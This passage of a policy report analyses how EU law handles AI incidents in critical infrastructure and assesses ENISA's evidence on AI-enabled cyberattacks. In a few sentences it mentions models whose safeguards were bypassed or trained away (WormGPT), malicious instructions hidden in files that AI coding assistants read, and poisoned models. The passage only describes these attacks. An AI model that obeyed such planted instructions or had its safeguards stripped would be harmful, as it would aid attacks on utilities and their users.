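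If the state has not identified the utility as critical, then under the Commission's draft guidelines the same sensor is not high-risk under Annex III, point 2, and the AI Act requires no report from anyone. The sensor could still be high-risk as part of regulated pressure equipment, under rules that start in August 2028. If the utility is large enough to be covered by NIS2, its deadlines under that directive stay the same.

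Finally, suppose the utility is critical but uses AI only to watch its network for intruders. The AI misses an intruder, who falsifies the readings of an ordinary sensor. A tool used solely for cybersecurity is not high-risk, so again only NIS2 applies.

| Case | High-risk under point 2? | AI Act report | NIS2 report by the utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor, critical utility | Yes | By the vendor within 2, 10 or 15 days if the harm is serious, unless Article 73(9) exempts it | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |
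| Same sensor, utility not critical | No, according to the draft guidelines | None | Same deadlines, if NIS2 covers the utility |
| AI only monitors the network, critical utility | No | None | 24 hours, 72 hours, one month |

The town loses its water supply in all three cases, but in two of them the authority responsible for AI products may never learn of the outage.

### Attempts to avoid duplication

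Even in the first case, the vendor may not have to report. Under the current Article 73(9), a provider of an Annex III system that has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law must report only infringements of obligations that protect fundamental rights. But this rule refers to the provider's own duties, and in the example the utility reports under NIS2. Some equipment manufacturers are also important entities under NIS2, but they report incidents that affect their own services, which is probably not equivalent to reporting a product's failure at a customer's site.

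The European Commission takes a broader view in its draft guidance on incidents. It concludes that, because the sectors in point 2 are subject to NIS2 and CER, only fundamental-rights incidents need reporting for any AI system under that point. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 73(9), and it conflicts with an earlier part of the same draft, which explains when an outage reported under NIS2 is also a serious incident under the AI Act. It would also mean that the two-day deadline for critical infrastructure almost never applies to the AI systems that the Act lists under critical infrastructure.

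The Commission's examples of what would remain reportable are also odd, though both describe serious wrongs. In one, an AI system cuts power to low-income areas first. In the other, a predictive-maintenance system delays pipe replacement in some neighbourhoods because of a variable correlated with ethnicity. But the Commission's later classification guidelines generally exclude predictive maintenance from the high-risk category. Operators would also have to watch for fundamental-rights infringements by systems that Article 27 exempts from a fundamental-rights assessment.

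The guidance on serious AI incidents was due by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and asked for views on the overlap with other reporting rules (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The consultation closed on 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. There is still time, because Article 73 cannot apply in critical infrastructure before December 2027, when stand-alone systems first count as high-risk.

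The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, offers a simpler way to avoid duplication. If a high-risk AI system meets those requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers the protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act, the system is presumed to meet that article's cybersecurity requirements. The July amendment repeated this rule in the AI Act, as Article 42(3), to make it more visible. The rule is in force, but the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements apply only from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk duties. The vendor must show separately that the system is accurate and robust.

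Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. If the intruder in the example used a flaw in the sensor's software, the vendor would have to report it whether or not the AI Act required another report.

NIS2 already encourages each member state to set up a single entry point for incident reports. The Commission's digital package of November 2025 would create one for the whole EU, run by ENISA, through which companies could report under NIS2, CER and several other laws. It would not cover reports under the AI Act. According to White & Case, lawmakers were still negotiating this part of the package in the summer of 2026. The present deadlines stand until they adopt it.

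### Double burden or different purposes

Businesses have complained about having to report the same event twice. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calls this one of their biggest concerns and welcomes the draft guidance as a much-needed clarification. The complaint has some force, since recital 106 of NIS2 acknowledges that reporting one incident to several authorities creates extra work and uncertainty. A small utility can also least spare staff for paperwork in the first days after an attack. Fines could add to the burden. NIS2 rules out a second fine where a data protection authority has already fined the same conduct, but it has no such rule for fines under the AI Act. The AI Act only requires authorities to take earlier fines into account.

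NIS2 and AI Act reports have different purposes. A NIS2 report helps the response team contain an attack and warn others about the intruder. An AI Act report is meant to reveal harmful patterns in a product and get the product corrected. If forty other utilities use the same sensor, the market surveillance authority can order the vendor to fix every unit, whereas the NIS2 authority supervises operators and would have to deal with each utility separately.

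This is a good reason to give both authorities the information, but not to make companies send it twice. NIS2 already requires its authorities to pass reports about critical entities to the CER authorities, and lawmakers could extend that duty to the market surveillance authorities. The Commission's reading of Article 73(9) would remove the vendor's report without replacing it, so the authority that can recall a faulty sensor might not learn of the fault.

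The complaint is weaker for the security duties themselves. Only the vendor can protect the training data and test the model against manipulated inputs before sale, and only the utility can control who has access to its network. Some of the paperwork overlaps, but the utility needs both protections, because a model poisoned before sale can still end up on a secure network.

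## AI-enabled attacks on essential services: ENISA's evidence and the rules for AI models

NIS2 doesn't require an operator to report whether an intruder used AI, and the operator often couldn't tell. A fraudulent email looks much the same whether a person or a chatbot wrote it. ENISA depends on reports from operators, authorities and the press, so it has difficulty counting AI-enabled attacks (those in which the attacker uses AI for at least one step).

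### How ENISA counts incidents

In ENISA's annual threat report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents that affected the EU between July 2024 and June 2025. They found most of the incidents in open sources, including attackers' own announcements, and added anonymised information from member states and ENISA's partners.

ENISA sorted the incidents by type, sector and apparent motive. Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding, made up 76.7% of the incidents. Hacktivists, who attack for political reasons, were behind almost 80%. Intruders got in through phishing in about 60% of cases and through software flaws in 21.3%. None of these breakdowns shows how many incidents involved attackers using AI.

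Boutemeur and colleagues acknowledge that their data is incomplete. Ransomware gangs and hacktivists often announce their attacks, but reports of espionage typically appear six months to more than four years later. More reports of a threat may also reflect the audience's interest rather than more attacks, which matters for AI because almost everyone in the security business is interested in it.

Essential entities accounted for 53.7% of the incidents. Many of the victims were probably government websites, since public administration was the most frequent target at 38.2%. Manufacturing, the fifth most targeted sector, accounted for 2.9%, so energy and water each accounted for no more than that. Only 2% of hacktivist incidents disrupted a service, according to the ENISA announcement reproduced in Al Jundi's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns*. This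 amounts to roughly 80 incidents in a year across all sectors.

### What the 2025 edition reports about AI

Under the heading "Predictable use of AI", Boutemeur and colleagues mostly describe familiar crimes committed with better tools. Criminals use language models to write phishing emails and develop malware, and they use AI to impersonate people's voices and faces. Groups linked to China, Iran and North Korea have used Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, mainly to help with research. Some attackers use models whose safeguards they have bypassed or removed through training, such as WormGPT. Since early 2025, sellers have also advertised stand-alone malicious systems that run on an attacker's own servers, where no AI company can monitor their use.

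Attackers also target AI itself. They have hidden malware in machine-learning models and software packages on public repositories. Researchers also found a way to hide malicious instructions in files that AI coding assistants read. Public evidence suggests that attacks on AI are less common than the misuse of ordinary AI tools.

The best-known number in the 2025 edition needs careful reading. In their summary, Boutemeur and colleagues write that AI-supported phishing reportedly made up more than 80% of observed social engineering worldwide by early 2025. Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or money, including through phone calls, text messages and fake websites. In the chapter on AI, they make a narrower claim, that over 80% of phishing emails identified between September 2024 and February 2025 used AI "to some extent". The footnote cites a report by KnowBe4, a company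 that sells anti-phishing training and email security.

So the figure covered only emails, but the summary applied it to all social engineering. "To some extent" could mean anything from a corrected spelling mistake to a fully automated campaign. The chapter doesn't explain how KnowBe4 recognised AI-written text, which is hard to do reliably. It also doesn't report how many of the emails deceived anyone, or how many went to essential services in Europe. It is quite plausible that most phishing emails now involve some AI, but the same may be true of ordinary business email.

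The summary states that AI has become "a defining element of the threat landscape". The main number it gives in support is the 80% figure, which is one vendor's statistic about email. The European Commission (2026) repeats the phrase in its action plan on cybersecurity and AI, and a copy of the plan on the Council of the EU's website cites the 2025 edition in a footnote.

### Why the 2026 figures do not show a trend

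The next edition appeared on 22 September 2026 and covers all of 2025. *Europe’s technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives its total as 8,257 incidents. In the edition's summary, ENISA (2026) notes the "continued integration" of AI into attacks by criminals, state-linked groups and disinformation networks, but gives no figure for it. ENISA's press release, *Exploring the evolution of the cyber threat landscape*, adds only that ENISA expects attackers to use emerging models more.

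| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Incidents | 4,875 | 8,257 |
| DDoS attacks | 76.7% | 51.3% |
| Break-ins | 17.8% ("intrusions") | 39.5% ("unauthorised access") |
| Ideological motive | Almost 80% | 57.3% |
| Financial motive | 13.4% ("cybercrime") | 29.3% |
| Espionage | 7.2% | 5.9% |
| Public administration | 38.2% | 31.8% |
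| Transport | 7.5% | 8% |
| Incidents involving AI | No headline figure | No headline figure |

The 69% rise in the total doesn't by itself show that attacks increased. Both editions cover January to June 2025, which is half of each reporting period. The categories also seem to have changed. The 2025 edition recorded about 870 intrusions, and the 2026 edition about 3,260 cases of unauthorised access. If ENISA had counted both in the same way, at least 2,390 of those cases must have occurred in the second half of 2025, compared with 870 in the previous twelve months. Wider collection and different labels probably explain much of the difference. ENISA used AI to help collect and process data for the 2026 edition, which may have turned up incidents that analysts would otherwise have missed.

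The year before, the count had changed by more, falling from 11,079 incidents in the 2024 edition to 4,875 in the next. *European Cyber Threat Landscape 2026* (Hamlaoui, 2026) attributes this fall to a change of method, and ENISA (2025) updated its methodology in August 2025. The percentages can also mislead, because the share of DDoS attacks fell sharply between the last two editions while their number rose from about 3,740 to about 4,240.

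For a utility, the most dangerous attacks are those on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes. In the 2025 edition, Boutemeur and colleagues give such systems 18.2% of "threat categories", next to 42.4% for mobile devices and 27.3% for web threats. OODA Loop's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency* seems to misread the 18.2% as a share of incidents. These figures can hardly be shares of all incidents, because DDoS attacks, mostly on websites, made up 76.7%. Still, pro-Russian hacktivists have increasingly attacked industrial control systems in Europe, particularly in Italy, since late 2024.

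The 2026 edition has a chapter on transport but none on energy or water. In transport, ENISA found that groups linked to China were still interested in maritime targets. Neither edition's headline figures include a count of AI-enabled attacks on power grids or waterworks.

### Use, speed and outages

ENISA has much better evidence that attackers use AI than that AI makes their attacks faster or more numerous, or that it has caused outages of essential services.

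Some of the evidence that attackers use AI comes from Google and OpenAI, which can see how people use their models. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* supports this evidence, finding that AI-generated deepfakes and voice phishing became more common during 2025. CERT-EU helps defend the EU's own institutions, and its data covers only them and the bodies around them, so it can't show how often utilities face such attacks.

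AI plausibly makes attacks faster or more numerous, but ENISA's evidence for this is limited. The agency's report on the state of cybersecurity in the Union, published on 10 November 2026, describes AI as a multiplier for both attack and defence. It also warns that better models speed up the discovery and exploitation of flaws, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*. Euronews put the point more strongly in its headline, *AI is industrialising cyberattacks, says EU cybersecurity agency* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, lists the uses of AI that ENISA found, including phishing, deepfakes, deceptive websites and automated searches for flaws. Neither Anadolu Ajansı nor Kitson reports a measurement that isolates AI's effect, such as how quickly attackers exploited new flaws with and without it.

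The number of known attackers is no better a measure. CERT-EU tracked 174 threat actors in 2025, up from 110 in 2024, but it attributes the growth in recorded cybercrime partly to its own wider monitoring, which uses automation and AI. Defenders who use AI will find more attacks even if attackers do nothing new.

ENISA (2026) published recommendations in July for dealing with "machine-speed threats". CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era* reports that the authorities and companies ENISA consulted feared that attackers would have working exploits before suppliers released a fix, and worried about old products that no longer receive fixes. Both fears are reasonable for a waterworks with twenty-year-old controllers, but they are expectations, and ENISA presents them as its stakeholders' concerns.

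For outages, the evidence is weakest. Several of those that ENISA describes had familiar causes:

- Ransomware at Split Airport in Croatia led to a temporary suspension of all flights.
- A data breach at a supplier paralysed an Italian transport company's ticketing for two days.
- Ransomware at a Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities.

ENISA doesn't attribute any of the three to AI.

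The most disruptive recent case began in October 2026, when attackers hit refrigeration systems at about 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets, according to the finance minister, quoted in AsiaOne's *Cyberattacks hit European supermarket chains and disrupt refrigeration systems* (2026). On 2 November, a second wave hit stores in at least nine other countries. Retailers threw food away, and investigators had not identified the attackers by the next day, according to AiSeek's *Refrigeration attacks hit stores in at least nine European countries* (2026).

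When he presented the November report, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, argued that these attacks and recent advances in AI models both show a need for faster information sharing. He did not claim that AI had caused the attacks. The report rates the threat to the EU as "substantial". Under ENISA's definition, this means that essential and important entities face a realistic possibility of serious disruption, according to EconoTimes' *EU Cybersecurity Posture Improves, but Threat Level Remains Substantial* (2026). The rating covers all kinds of cyber threats.

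Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Suspected Cyberattacks Disrupt European Grocer Refrigeration as UK Warns of AI Risk* (2026). This too is a forecast, and no AI-caused outage has been confirmed. But the lack of confirmation is only weak evidence that none has happened, because investigators may not be able to tell whether AI caused an outage, and nobody has to report that it did.

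ENISA's figures also lag behind the technology, since the latest incident in the 2026 edition dates from December 2025. The Commission's action plan cites research by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggests that the most advanced models can complete longer and longer cybersecurity tasks without human help. According to the copy of the plan on the Council of the EU's website, the estimated length of those tasks has been doubling over months rather than years. These were controlled tests, so they don't show how the models would fare against a well-defended utility. But if that pace continues, ENISA's data from 2025 will be a poor guide to what attackers could attempt in 2027.

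### Which rules reach the attacker's AI

The high-risk rules don't apply to the attacker's tool, because Annex III classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends. A chatbot doesn't become a safety component of a waterworks when a criminal uses it to attack it, and a program built for crime, such as WormGPT, isn't a safety component either.

The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computation. Under Article 55, providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must also report serious incidents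 to the AI Office and protect their models against theft.

Recital 110 of the AI Act gives examples of the risks lawmakers had in mind: disruptions of critical sectors, offensive cyber capabilities such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and a model's capacity to interfere with critical infrastructure. A provider could therefore hardly argue that its risk assessment need not cover attacks on a power grid.

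The details are in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter names cyber offence as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, along with chemical and other mass-casualty weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for unskilled people and making skilled attackers more effective. A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. This leaves much to the company's judgement, although the AI Office can challenge it. Providers that don't sign must show some other way that they comply with Article 55.

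The code could also produce evidence that ENISA lacks. If a signatory learns that its model may have contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it must send the AI Office a first report within two days. This is the only reporting duty discussed here that depends on whether the attacker used AI. It applies only if the signatory finds out, which is more likely when the attacker used an account on the signatory's own service.

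These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the 2026 delay to the high-risk rules didn't affect them. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used these powers over a cyber risk.

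The rules work best for models that a provider runs on its own servers, because the provider can refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious use and close an attacker's account. The Commission notes in its action plan that supervision is also easier while only a few companies can build the most capable models.

They work much less well for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Article 55 still applies to open-weight models with systemic risk, because the Act's open-source exemptions don't cover them. But the provider has to rely almost entirely on testing before release, because afterwards it can't see who uses the model. An order to withdraw the model would not delete the copies people have downloaded. Users can also train the safeguards away. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if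 the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original, and removing safeguards takes far less than that.

The provider of a model trained with less computing power than the Act's threshold may have no duties under Article 55 until the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk, even if the model is good at finding software flaws. The Act does not apply to a provider that never offers its model in the EU, though an attacker elsewhere can still use that model against a European grid.

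Criminals will not comply with risk-assessment rules, so the relevant law for them is Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. It requires states to set a maximum prison sentence of at least five years for seriously disrupting the information systems of critical infrastructure, whatever tools the attacker used. States must also punish people who make or sell programs designed primarily for such attacks and intend them to be used that way. This could cover the seller of a malicious chatbot, though a prosecution would require the police to identify the seller and a state to agree to hand them over.
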